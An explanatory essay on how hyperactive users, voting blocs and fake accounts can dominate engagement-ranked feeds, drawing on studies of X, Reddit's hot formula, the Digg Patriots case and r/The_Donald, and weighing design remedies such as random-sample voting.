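# How small, highly motivated groups can dominate engagement-ranked feeds, and what this implies for recommender design

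## How a ranked feed turns votes into visibility

An engagement-ranked feed is a list of posts ordered mainly by readers' reactions, such as votes, likes, shares, comments or viewing time. The front page of Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, works this way, as do the default feeds of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter). A chronological feed, the older design, puts the newest post on top. Ranking spares readers from sifting through thousands of posts, and it uses their behaviour in place of an editor's judgement. Its weakness is that few readers react to what they see, so those who react very often, or who agree to react together, can end up choosing what everybody else sees.

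On Reddit, a registered user can give a post one upvote or one downvote. The site subtracts the downvotes from the upvotes and ranks posts with higher scores higher, adjusting somewhat for age.

X relies on predictions of how users will react to posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the process through the company's published code. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each candidate. Filters run before and after this step to remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

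The score behind the order is a weighted sum, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will react in way k (by replying, reposting, liking and so on), and wₖ is the weight X gives that reaction. In 2023 X published weights that included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 5% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.47 on these three terms. In August 2026 X published new weights, including 5.0 for a reply, which would cut this post's reply term from 0.27 to 0.10. Because the terms are added together, a high chance of one reaction can make up for a low chance of another, so a post that hardly anyone is likely to reply to can still rank high on likes.

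The prediction models use past engagement as one of their inputs, so people who react a lot still influence the order, though less directly than voters on Reddit do. Outsiders have difficulty establishing how large that influence is. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the code X released in 2025 where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release.

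### The feedback loop

Both designs create the same feedback loop. Reactions raise a post's position, which exposes it to more readers, who leave more reactions. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one.

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, tested how a single vote affects a Reddit post's later score. Their program sampled 93,019 new posts in late 2013 and early 2014. It gave a random third one upvote and another third one downvote, left the rest alone, and recorded the scores four days later. Excluding the added vote, the upvoted posts scored 11.02% higher on average than the untouched ones and were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A downvote lowered the average score by 5.15%.

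The median final score was 2, with or without the planted upvote, and the averages depend heavily on a few very successful posts. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop in which only posts that have begun to climb get the chance to climb further. But the planted upvote changed both the post's rank and its displayed score, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from herding, the tendency of people to vote as earlier voters visibly did.

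Attention on ranked feeds is very concentrated. In a collection of X posts about the 2024 US election, Li and Gao found that the top tenth of posts received 98.1% of all impressions. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 posts by 8,148 users in the first eight days of March 2026. The top 1% of those users drew 61.5% of the engagement. Ranking may not be the only cause, since a well-known account would attract a large audience in a chronological feed too.

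### Popularity and quality

Popularity-based ranking orders items by how much positive reaction they have received. Quality-based ranking orders them by a direct judgement of merit, or by an estimate of how highly readers would rate them if all items had equal exposure.

Ranking posts by total upvotes can produce a very different order from ranking them by the share of readers who upvote. Suppose one post has had 10,000 readers and 200 upvotes, while another has had 500 readers and 40 upvotes. Ranking by total upvotes puts the first post well ahead. But only 2% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 8% for the second post, which would probably have received more upvotes if both had had the same number of readers. The feedback loop makes this mismatch worse because it sends the next readers to the post that already has the most.

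Dividing votes by readers corrects for exposure but not for who votes. If the 40 upvotes came from the author's friends, the 8% is a poor guide to what anyone else would think.

### Who posts

A common rule of thumb, "90-9-1", holds that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) points out that researchers have never tested the rule rigorously, and the measured figures depend on what one counts. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, though a change of survey method makes the trend only indicative. That is far more than the rule's 10%, but it counts someone who comments once a year the same as someone who comments fifty times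 a day.

Kim and Noh collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. The data exclude readers who never commented, so the inequality among all readers was greater still. Commenting was most unequal in political news and on the most popular stories, and the inequality jumped during presidential elections.

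Across periods, platforms and cultures, a small and very active minority produces most political content while most users read in silence. Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) call this the production–consumption gap in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, and argue that citizens and researchers both draw wrong conclusions about the silent users. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, notes that one of their proposed remedies is to show how many people viewed a post beside how many shared it, which would at least count the silent readers.

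*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) gives some idea of how the gap arises. The researchers recruited 520 Americans into six new private Reddit forums and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. All 5,819 comments came from 331 of the members, and the busiest wrote 114. Members who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, the members who found the discussions toxic wrote the most. Paying people $2 for each day on which they commented evened out participation somewhat, but reminders to be civil did not. Members whose earlier comments had earned upvotes tended to comment more afterwards. This exploratory finding suggests that voters influence who keeps writing as well as which posts rise.

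The group that dominates posting can also change faster than the audience does. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two national election surveys to estimate the party balance of users and of posts. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead in political posts, although users overall still leaned slightly Democratic. Political posting had fallen on Twitter and Facebook, and people with the strongest partisan feelings still posted the most.

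Readers do not seem to notice how few people write much of what they see. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared public guesses with data on Reddit accounts over 18 months. They found that 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment, and that those accounts wrote about a third of all content on the site, toxic or not. Across three surveys of 1,090 Americans in total, participants guessed on average that about 41% of accounts had posted such a comment. Yet in the first survey, they estimated that these accounts produced 38% of the content, close to the true 33%.

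The 3.1% comes from a strict test in which software had to estimate that nine in ten people would call a comment severely toxic. Lowering the threshold to five in ten raises the share of accounts to 33.1% and removes most of the error, but people still overestimated the share at every threshold that Lee and colleagues tried.

### Who votes

Small groups can dominate a feed by voting as well as by posting. Prolific authors write many of the posts a feed selects from, but prolific voters decide which of those posts rise, even if they never post. Voting is harder to study because sites like Reddit show who wrote a post but hide who upvoted it. The available figures suggest that voting is at least as unequal as posting. On Bluesky, a network where users can build feeds for others to follow, people who had liked any of these feeds had liked about 15 on average, while the most active user had liked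 16,132 (*Bluesky*, 2024).

Frequent voters may also want different things from other readers. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing the other side got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with it constructively. A broader sample of 856 American adults, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. This is partly because the people who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority who do like the dismissive ones. But the others admitted that they too would reward dismissive tweets more, despite disapproving of them. Getting more readers to vote would therefore close only part of the gap between what a feed promotes and what its readers approve of.

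Low turnout makes small groups very powerful. Suppose a site has 100,000 readers and 50 posts, and 0.25% of the readers vote, the rate that Glenski and colleagues estimated for Reddit's daily visitors. If each voter casts one vote, that makes 250 votes, or five per post if they spread evenly. If another 100 readers, 0.1% of the total, all vote for the same post, it will have 105 votes. Real votes never spread evenly, but another post would need 42% of the 250 ordinary votes to match it.

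In general, with N readers, a turnout of t and P posts, a group of b people outweighs the ordinary voters on its chosen post whenever

b > tN / P

Turnout matters as much as the size of the site. If 5% of ordinary readers voted instead of 0.25%, each post would average 100 ordinary votes, and the group would only match them. At the 0.25% rate, 100 readers would cast an average of 0.25 votes on a post, so the group multiplies its weight by 400 when every member votes. Where a site allows each user one vote on every post, the same 100 people can give ten posts 100 votes each and take the top ten places.

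### Three sources of concentrated influence

A lead of this kind can come from hyperactive users, a voting bloc or fake accounts. Hyperactive users react or post far more than the typical user, and many of them act independently. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) describes "boosters", accounts that had shared one other user's posts thousands of times. A voting bloc is a group of real people who agree to vote the same way on the same items. Fake accounts let a few people or programs pose as many, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone uses such accounts to gain votes.

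Fake accounts, voting blocs and hyperactive users can produce results that look identical on screen, but they differ in which assumption behind the vote count they break, if any. Reading a count of 105 as the opinion of 105 people assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that each person judged the post independently. Fake accounts break the first assumption. A voting bloc breaks the second, because its members are real and vote once each but have settled their vote in advance. (Ordinary voters are not perfectly independent either when they can see earlier votes, because of herding.) A hyperactive user acting alone breaks neither assumption, since the account is genuine and the opinions, though numerous, are the user's own.

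Each failure therefore needs its own remedy. Tying every account to one person would shut out fake accounts but do nothing about the 100 voters in the example. Software that looks for accounts that vote alike might catch those 100, but it could also catch friends with similar tastes, and it would miss a lone user who votes on everything. Such users may be common. Kim and Noh found too little bot-like repetition in the Naver comments to explain the inequality, which leaves people who simply commented a great deal. Because these users aren't deceiving anyone, a site that wants to limit them has to decide openly that one person's hundredth reaction should count for less than the first.

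## The Digg Patriots: an organised voting bloc, 2009–2010

Digg was a website whose users decided which news stories appeared on its front page. Anyone with an account could submit a link, and other users could vote for it (a "digg") or against it (a "bury"). By 2006 the site had about 30 million visitors a month. In May 2009 a group of conservative users, the Digg Patriots, began to coordinate their votes in private, mainly to bury links they considered liberal. Opponents published thousands of the group's emails in 2010, which left a more detailed record than exists for most voting blocs.

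### From the queue to the front page

New links went into Digg's "Upcoming" section, with the newest on top. A link that quickly gathered enough diggs moved to the front page, while the others slid down the queue as new ones arrived. Digg kept the exact promotion rule secret, but Zhu (2009), in *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network*, inferred its general form from a month of votes in March and April 2009. Users submitted 257,536 stories that month, and 4,571 of them (1.8%) reached the front page. Of these, 88.4% got there within a day, and none took longer than three days. Every promoted story had at least 15 diggs before promotion, a number that 92.1% of the other stories never reached.

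Zhu found that stories received 456% more diggs after promotion to the front page than in an equally long period before it. But few users chose which stories were promoted. Only about 22% of the users in the sample dugg anything that month, and each of the 100 most influential voters helped promote between 14% and 35% of all front-page stories.

Once a story had enough buries, it disappeared from Upcoming, where it would normally have stayed for about 24 hours, and could no longer reach the front page. Zhu found stories that never reached the front page despite many diggs, including one with 1,936, and took some of these cases as evidence that Digg censored advertisements and offensive material. But Zhu counted only diggs, so user buries could also explain some of these cases.

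Two changes in May 2009 probably helped a group like the Patriots. Digg dropped "shouts", a feature for sending links to friends on the site, which gave organised users a reason to move their messages elsewhere. It also made the link to its Upcoming queue less prominent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Digg* (2009) reported, and Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, wanted to remove the section. If fewer ordinary visitors looked through the queue, a bloc would have fewer votes to outweigh.

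### How the group worked

In the MIT master's thesis *User-Generated Censorship*, Peterson (2013) examined 12,742 of the group's messages, covering 11 months. Two users known as Lizbett and VRayZ had founded the group as an invitation-only mailing list, with at least 54 members. Members who spotted a new liberal link sent it to the list with a call to bury it, and others replied once they had done so. Some also reported the link to Digg as spam or as a duplicate. The messages contain almost 7,000 different Digg links that the group targeted. The true total was higher, since the opponent who exposed the group believed its members had exchanged 30,000 to 40,000 messages, and the archive holds fewer than half that many.

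The mailing list let the group act quickly. R.J. Carter, a member who wrote to Peterson in 2013, explained that "a mass of early burials" would keep a story off the front page when the same number spread over time would not. Suppose a story needs 100 diggs for promotion, gains ten an hour, and disappears once it has 20 buries. If 20 people bury it in the first hour, it disappears with ten diggs. But if they bury it at a rate of one an hour, it reaches the front page in its tenth hour with only ten buries.

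With about 50 members, the Digg Patriots could do more by burying stories than by digging them. Gawker's *Is Digg Being Hijacked by a Right-Wing Fringe Group?* reproduced an exchange in which Lizbett asked members to watch for an article that she expected someone to submit. When it appeared, a member called for buries, and about ten minutes later another announced that they had buried it when it had only five diggs. Promotion was much harder. One member spent over a month finding enough allies to give each of their submissions 125 diggs, and Lizbett complained that one of her stories, despite having more than 300 diggs, had stayed off the front page until she wrote to Digg.

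The group also had a rule against commenting on a liberal post in its first 24 hours. Members believed that Digg counted comments as a sign of interest, so that even an angry reply would help a post rise. Peterson's *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, a shorter account of the case, states as fact that Digg's formula worked this way. Members vented on the mailing list instead, and started conversations under one another's submissions to attract more comments.

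To get their own stories promoted, the Patriots needed votes from outside the group. Digg let two users become "mutuals", which made it easy for each to see what the other had submitted. A member called J. advised keeping between 90 and 130 mutuals, voting for their submissions early and reliably, and dropping anyone who did not return the favour. J. did not care about mutuals' politics and was happy to keep a feminist environmentalist who voted dependably, but advised against mutuals east of the Middle East because the time difference would make their votes late. A conservative story could therefore be promoted by votes from people who disagreed with it or had never read it.

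Lizbett led a voting bloc and was also a hyperactive user. Between April 2009 and August 2010 she dugg 76,000 links, around 150 a day, and submitted over 1,600. Of her submissions, 20% reached the front page, about 11 times the success rate of all submissions in Zhu's month. This comparison overstates the effect of coordination, because someone with her experience would probably have beaten the average without allies.

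### How much difference the group made

The best-known figure comes from an opponent, a progressive blogger who wrote as OleOleOlson and exposed the group on AlterNet, a left-leaning news site, on 5 August 2010. In the article's opening, which MuslimMatters' *News and Views* (2010) reposted, Olson accused the Patriots of burying over 90% of the articles by "certain users and websites" within one to three hours. Landman's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content* later broadened the claim, applying the 90% to liberal users' content in general.

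This number warrants caution. Olson was the opponent the Patriots hated most, and had published guides that taught progressives to use mutuals in the same way. Olson said that a disaffected member had leaked the emails, while Carter accused Olson's team of hacking his account. Peterson could not find Digg's own data for the period and called the group's exact impact uncertain. Since about 98% of all stories never reached the front page, most of the stories the Patriots buried would have failed anyway.

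The emails suggest that the group could hurt individual users but did not control the site. Members shared a screenshot showing that they had buried four of the last five articles by a liberal user they were tracking. But in December 2009 one of them complained that another liberal was reaching the front page so often that the group must be "falling down on the job". In March 2010 VRayZ thought that another 10 or 15 active members could turn Digg conservative, which implies that it had not yet become so. The members were writing privately to allies, so they had little reason to play down their success.

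### The case for an organised minority

The Patriots believed that liberals far outnumbered them on Digg, and some members thought this justified organising. Peterson sets out the argument for this defence, which treats the Patriots' organising as a get-out-the-vote campaign. Digg expected its users to vote independently, but counting independent votes is not politically neutral, because it reproduces the politics of the majority. Suppose 600 liberals and 400 conservatives each digg every story from their own side. Every liberal story gets 600 diggs and every conservative story 400. If the front page has ten places and there are at least ten liberal stories, conservative stories get none, although conservatives make up 40% of the voters.

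The argument's arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that liberals were a majority of Digg's voters. How far the argument excuses the Patriots depends on what they did. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, thought there had been wrongdoing but found it hard to say what it was, since any user was surely entitled to bury every article from a viewpoint they disliked.

Secrecy may be what separated the Patriots from political parties, which campaign in public, where opponents can see the effort and answer it. The Patriots hid their campaign and told new members to do the same. *Who's Gaming Digg?*, in The Awl, called the group's fault dishonesty and described "censorship" as too grand a word for people without power. Some of the secrecy resulted from Digg's ban on any "organized effort" to affect the rankings, since organising openly would also have risked expulsion. The secrecy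 did most harm to readers, who assumed the front page reflected many people's separate judgements.

Using multiple accounts is much harder to defend. Gawker reported, based on AlterNet's evidence, that members regularly created duplicate accounts, replaced accounts that Digg had banned, and circulated advice on how to do both. The Next Web's *Conservative Activists Infect Digg Using Massive Bury Brigade* (2010) made the same distinction, saying that Digg's rules allowed people to bury stories for political reasons but not to vote more than once. When members of a bloc vote more than once, the bloc appears to have more support than it does, and some of its accounts are fake. It is unclear how many of the 54 did this.

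The defence also applies better to promoting stories than to burying them. A minority can get a hearing by digging its own stories. Burying the other side's stories hides them from everyone else, including readers in neither camp. VRayZ wrote that burying liberals was half the reason to use Digg.

*Buried By The Brigade At Digg*, an August 2010 Slashdot essay, argues that dishonestly promoting a story does at least as much damage as burying one. Its reasoning is that readers have a fixed amount of attention, so a group that pushes one story up takes readers from all the stories below it, while burying a story harms only that story and slightly helps the rest. The damage from promotion goes unnoticed, on this account, because it is spread over so many stories.

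Several readers replied that promotion tends to correct itself and burying does not, because thousands of people can bury a bad story once it reaches the front page, but nobody sees a good story after it disappears from the queue. This objection is convincing for Digg, where even a thousand diggs could not bring a buried story back. It is weaker for sites where upvotes can cancel downvotes, but even there a post that sinks early loses most of the readers who might have upvoted it.

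### When coordination makes users better off

Users can also coordinate their votes to help others rather than to defeat a rival camp. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked when a group can improve other people's recommendations by deliberately misreporting its own tastes. In their model, a system recommends one item to each user. It takes a table of how much every user likes every item, breaks it down into patterns of shared taste, and keeps only the patterns whose strength, called a singular value, exceeds a threshold α. If k people give an item the rating r, and neither they nor the item have any other ratings, the strength is r√k. A small group's tastes can fall below the threshold, in which case the system learns nothing about them and recommends popular items that the group does not want.

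Users from the majority can prevent this by giving a niche item a rating of η, even though they have no interest in it. The plan is guaranteed to work under two conditions. First, η must be lower than the rating that any majority user gives their own favourite, or the system might start recommending the niche item to the wrong people. Second,

α² < min{σ², cη² + q} − ηA√n

Here c is the number of participants, and q is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans, so cη² + q measures how visible the item has become. The symbol σ denotes the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, n is the number of popular items, and A is the highest total rating that the participants give to any one popular item. The term with A accounts for the possibility that the false ratings make the niche item harder to distinguish from the participants' real favourites.

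Suppose there are 100 popular items, each with 25 fans who rate it 4 and rate nothing else. Each popular item has a strength of 4√25 = 20. A niche item with four fans, who also rate it 4, has a strength of 4√4 = 8, so a system with a threshold of 10 ignores it. Now suppose 50 majority users, each with a different favourite, give the niche item a 2. The right-hand side becomes min{400, 200 + 64} − 2 × 4 × 10 = 184, which is more than α² = 100. The four fans then get the item they want, and everyone else still gets their favourite.

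Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a recommender on the records of 85,238 users, then retrained it after altering the records so that 80% of the readers of popular books had each added a book by one of ten niche authors. Of the 15 test readers who had actually chosen Edwidge Danticat's book, the recommender suggested it to one before the change and 14 after. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. The result shows that the effect is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it occurs, because each author had only 10 to 26 such test readers and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of an audience.

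These conditions are far from those on Digg. In the model, members of the majority help a minority whose tastes the system has missed, they only raise ratings, and each user gets separate recommendations. The Patriots were a self-declared minority acting for themselves. They mostly voted stories down, and everyone shared one front page, where promoting one story displaced another. Fedorova and colleagues leave coordinated negative ratings to future work. Their result therefore supports organised boosting on personalised feeds but does not justify burying. Trying to influence other people's feeds may be common. Of the 100 users they surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to affect what others saw.

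### Removing the bury button

Digg was already preparing a new version of the site when AlterNet published its accusations. The redesign, released later that month, removed both the bury button and mutuals, partly to stop group burying. Users instead got a button that hid a story from their own view. In a post quoted in Know Your Meme's *digg v4*, Rose explained that if enough people hid the same story, a moderator would check whether it broke the rules. A group could still trigger a review, but could no longer remove a story by its own votes. The Slashdot essay warned that groups would abuse reports too, and suggested tracking the share of viewers who report a story. This share should stay steady if the story really breaks the rules, and jump when an organised group arrives.

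None of this prevented people from agreeing to digg the same stories. Rose stressed that all diggs still counted equally, so a hundred friends voting together had the same weight as a hundred strangers. Soon after the launch, one prominent user found that six publishers and the broadcaster Leo Laporte had dominated the front page for three days, which Rose attributed to users' diggs. Popular publishers have many followers, so this does not prove collusion, but it does show that a few sources can dominate a front page even when users can't bury stories.

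Digg had once tried to limit the effect of coordinated voting. According to Resig's *Making Digg Relevant*, the site began counting the votes of users who often chose the same articles as a single vote. Resig objected that the more an honest person used Digg, the more often they would agree with someone by chance, and the less their vote would count.

The removal of the bury button did not last. Many users hated the new version, and within a few months a new chief executive, Matt Williams, promised to bring the button back. The Mary Sue pointed out that organised burying might come back with it.

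### Random-sample voting

The Slashdot essay proposed a remedy that works against coordinated voting, whether the aim is to promote a story or bury it. Before giving a story a large boost, the site would show it to randomly chosen users and ask them to vote it up or down. The author's friends could no longer decide the result by showing up to vote, because the site would choose the voters.

Suppose a bloc has 500 members on a site with 100,000 users. If 250 other people vote on a story, the bloc outvotes them two to one. If the site instead polled a random sample of 200 users, the sample would contain one bloc member on average, and the chance of five or more would be below half a percent. Even five could change the result by only 2.5 percentage points. To control a vote by random sample, a bloc would need to make up a large part of the site's users.

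This protection weakens when most people ignore the request. If bloc members always answer and other users answer at a rate r, then a bloc that makes up a share s of all users supplies this share of the answers:

s / (s + (1 − s)r)

If s = 0.5% and r = 22% (the share of Digg users who dugg anything in Zhu's month), the bloc casts about 2% of the votes. If r falls to 1%, it casts a third. Asking more people, which is the essay's answer to non-response, would not change that share. With r at 1%, asking 20,000 users would bring in about 199 ordinary votes and 100 from the bloc. The site would have to raise the response rate, for example by asking each person rarely or by rewarding answers.

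Random raters may also know or care little about a story's subject, so a specialised story could do badly. HotOrNot, a site where people rated photos of one another, already used a form of random sampling, but judging an article takes minutes rather than the second needed for a photo. Even Digg users, who chose what to vote on, often did not take that long. About 35% of diggs came within a minute of the same user's previous one, which Zhu thought too quick for someone to have found and read an article.

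Sampling would also have added work and delay. Collecting 200 ratings for each of the roughly 8,300 stories that users submitted to Digg every day would have required about 1.7 million ratings daily. Testing only the 150 or so stories about to reach the front page would have required 30,000, but each story would have had to wait for its result, on a site where most successful stories rose within a day. This smaller test would not have protected the Patriots' targets, which disappeared long before they came near promotion. To protect them, Digg would also have had to consult a sample before removing a story.

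Random sampling stops a small group from passing itself off as the majority, but even a perfect sample would not resolve the Patriots' original complaint. If 60% of a site's users are liberal, about 60% of a typical sample will be too, and if people vote by party, the majority's stories will still take every place on the front page.

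## Reddit and r/The_Donald: early votes and one community's grip on the front page

Unlike Digg, which kept its promotion rule secret, Reddit once published the code that ranked its posts, so anyone could calculate how much a vote was worth and how long its effect would last. In 2016 r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, became so good at promoting its posts that it once held 15 of the top 50 places on the site. Reddit changed its ranking twice that year, partly to stop the forum from dominating.

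### The "hot" formula

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators. The published code gave every post a "hotness", and posts with a higher number went higher on the page. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets it out:

f = y log₁₀ z + t / 45,000

Here t is the time of submission, in seconds after a fixed moment in December 2005. The net score is upvotes minus downvotes, and z is its absolute value, or 1 if the net score is zero. The value of y is 1 if the net score is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. For any post with more upvotes than downvotes, f is t/45,000 plus the logarithm of the net score.

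A base-10 logarithm rises by 1 each time the net score grows tenfold, so a post's first 10 votes add 1 to its ranking score, the next 90 add another 1, and the next 900 add another 1. Submitting a post 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds 1, so a new post with 10 votes ties with a post that has 100 votes and is 12.5 hours older.

| Net score | Head start over a post with a net score of 1 | Value of one more upvote |
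|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 12.5 hours | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 25 hours | about 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 37.5 hours | about 20 seconds |

This is a form of time decay, although a post's number never falls with age. Newer posts start from a higher number, which has the same effect on the order. Olson (2014), in *The window of virality on Reddit*, noted that most posts on the front page were less than 12 hours old, and that a post with a score of 4,000 could rank below one with 3,000. Under the formula, this happens once the higher-scoring post is about 94 minutes older.

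The formula includes the number of votes but not when people cast them. Early votes help a post more because they raise its rank while it is still young. Suppose two posts go up at noon and both reach a net score of 100, one at 12:20 and the other at midnight. At 12:20, a new post would need 94 votes to match the first. At midnight, a new post would need only 11 to match either of them, so the slower post reaches 100 when that score no longer gives it much advantage over new posts.

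Early downvotes could hurt a post even more. In Miller's version of the formula, a net score of −10 lowers a post's ranking as much as being 12.5 hours older. Business Insider's *Two Programmers Claim Reddit's Voting Algorithm Is Flawed* describes a harsher rule in an earlier version of the public code, under which a new post with a negative net score ranked below posts from the previous year. One of the programmers called this a "purgatory" where nobody would see the post again. A user of the technology forum Hacker News disputed the claim. If the claim was right, a handful of people watching for new posts could have removed them from view, much as the Digg Patriots did with buries.

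Miller also asked what formula would serve readers best, and arrived at nearly the same one. Suppose a reader likes a story with a probability that the votes so far can estimate, gains one unit from a new story they like, loses one from a new story they dislike, and gets nothing from a story they have already seen. If readers return at random, every S seconds on average, the chance that a reader has not yet seen a story of age a is e^(−a/S). With U upvotes and D downvotes, the expected benefit of showing the story is

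(U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−a/S)

Taking the logarithm turns this into Reddit's formula, with S equal to 5.43 hours, except that Reddit does not divide by the total number of votes. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes therefore ties with one of the same age that has 100 upvotes and no downvotes, although 47% of the first post's voters disliked it. This helps any community that can deliver a large number of upvotes, even when many other users downvote its posts. Miller suggested adding the division but warned that the model would move exceptional stories down the page too quickly, because it treats every liked story as equally valuable.

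The published formula did not fully explain the front page. R-bloggers' *The reddit Front Page is Not a Meritocracy* tracked about 15,000 posts for six weeks and found that other factors besides votes and age had an important influence on rank.

### What one early vote does

Glenski and colleagues, who found that a single planted upvote raised a post's average final score by about 11%, also tested timing by delaying the vote by up to 60 minutes. They expected immediate votes to have a larger effect, but the delay made little difference to the average. This is weak evidence against the value of early votes, because all the planted votes were early. Under the ranking formula, a post needs only about 20% more votes to make up for being an hour older. The experiment did not test votes that arrive half a day late.

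A single upvote raised a post's chance of reaching a score of 1,000 by 7.9%, and its chance of reaching 2,000 by more than three times as much. A single downvote lowered the median score from 2 to 1 but did not reduce a post's chance of becoming very popular.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, argued that added visibility, rather than herding, explained most of the gain from an upvote. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually collect more of them. In their parallel experiment on 96,486 comments, a planted upvote did not reliably raise the average score, as it should have if readers simply copied earlier voters. An extra upvote may do little for a comment's visibility because Reddit sorts comments only against others replying to the same post or comment.

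A planted downvote, however, cut a comment's average score by 37.4%. The researchers thought this was probably because Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote may hide a comment in a long thread. They could not check this because they had not recorded each comment's position. In an earlier experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a planted upvote raised a comment's final score even though the site listed comments by time, which suggests that herding can also work without any change in rank.

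Separating the two causes requires changing a post's position without changing its votes. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) did this with screenshots of r/popular, a Reddit page that lists the most active posts from across the site. The researchers showed 585 American Reddit users three sets of ten posts and asked them to pick one to three posts from each set to read further. They rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different positions, and they hid the vote and comment counts from some participants.

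Posts in positions six to ten had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same posts in first position. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 94% named the post's content. Position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought a post was.

The study is strong evidence that position matters, but only weak evidence against herding. Showing the counts made no significant difference, which supports the visibility explanation, but the estimate was imprecise, ranging from 23% lower odds of being chosen to 63% higher. All the posts were already popular, so readers may have learned little from the counts, and the study measured what people chose to read rather than how they voted.

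The share of Reddit's readers who vote is uncertain. Glenski and colleagues estimated it at 0.25% of daily visitors, but acknowledged that this figure did not come directly from their data. Glenski and Weninger's later paper uses the 90-9-1 rule, which would make voters about 10% of users. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 readers and 50 posts, that turnout would give each post an average of 200 votes instead of five, and a group of 100 voters would fall well short of that average.

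### Fake accounts on small and large forums

Glenski and Weninger planted one vote at a time and expected several votes to have a larger effect. They describe "vote nudging", or asking a few friends to upvote a new post, as the easiest and most common kind of manipulation. VICE reported that researchers at Thinkst, a consulting firm, tried a much larger intervention with fake accounts. On r/netsec, a forum with about 130,000 subscribers, they easily moved posts to the front page, but they had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than six million.

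This difference is to be expected if more people vote on each post in the larger forum. If equal shares of subscribers voted and both forums had the same number of posts, a group would need about 46 times as many accounts to have the same effect on the larger one. The researchers could still push posts down on the larger forum, in one case from 70 points to 30. In the hot formula, that loss has the same effect as making the post 4.6 hours older. Moderators on the smaller forum identified only 20 of the 50 fake accounts.

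Thinkst reported the software flaws it found and published its results, but did not tell Reddit's moderators. Its researchers apologised to Reddit users the following year. Glenski and Weninger had also altered the scores of live posts that users were voting on. They had approval from a university ethics board, but Reddit was not involved in the design. They added random votes across the site, while Thinkst used its accounts to try to determine what particular communities would see.

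### How r/The_Donald reached the top

r/The_Donald did not need fake accounts to get its posts seen. Reddit had a page called r/all, which ranked popular posts from nearly all its communities together. It also let moderators pin, or "sticky", a post to the top of their own forum, a feature meant for keeping something in view. On r/The_Donald, moderators pinned posts that they wanted members to upvote. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, complained that the forum used pinning to "slingshot" posts into r/all, according to the Daily Herald's *Behind Reddit's crackdown on pro-Trump board, 'most toxic users'*.

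Pinning works because it concentrates votes. Suppose members of a forum cast 10,000 upvotes in an evening, and a post needs 1,000 to reach the top of r/all. If they spread their votes evenly over 100 posts, each gets 100 and none reaches the top. If moderators direct the votes evenly to ten posts, each gets the 1,000 it needs. Members do not have to vote more often, or even know they are part of a campaign, because the pinned post is the first one they see. The Digg Patriots needed a private mailing list to concentrate their votes, whereas r/The_Donald could use a public feature of Reddit.

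It is less clear that the members formed a voting bloc. Some probably upvoted whatever the moderators pinned, but others may have judged each post and liked it, as one would expect on a fan forum. The moderators chose which posts to put in front of members, and members then upvoted those posts.

The forum's most striking success came after moderators of r/news, one of Reddit's largest forums, deleted many posts and comments about the shooting at an Orlando nightclub on 12 June 2016. Users accused them of hiding the gunman's religion, while the moderators blamed automatic filters and an effort to keep out organised groups. The Daily Beast's *Reddit Turns to ‘The Donald’ for News* reported that r/news lost 78,836 subscribers that day and that r/The_Donald gained 11,712, making it one of the site's 300 largest communities. At the time of the report, 15 of the top 50 posts on Reddit came from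 r/The_Donald.

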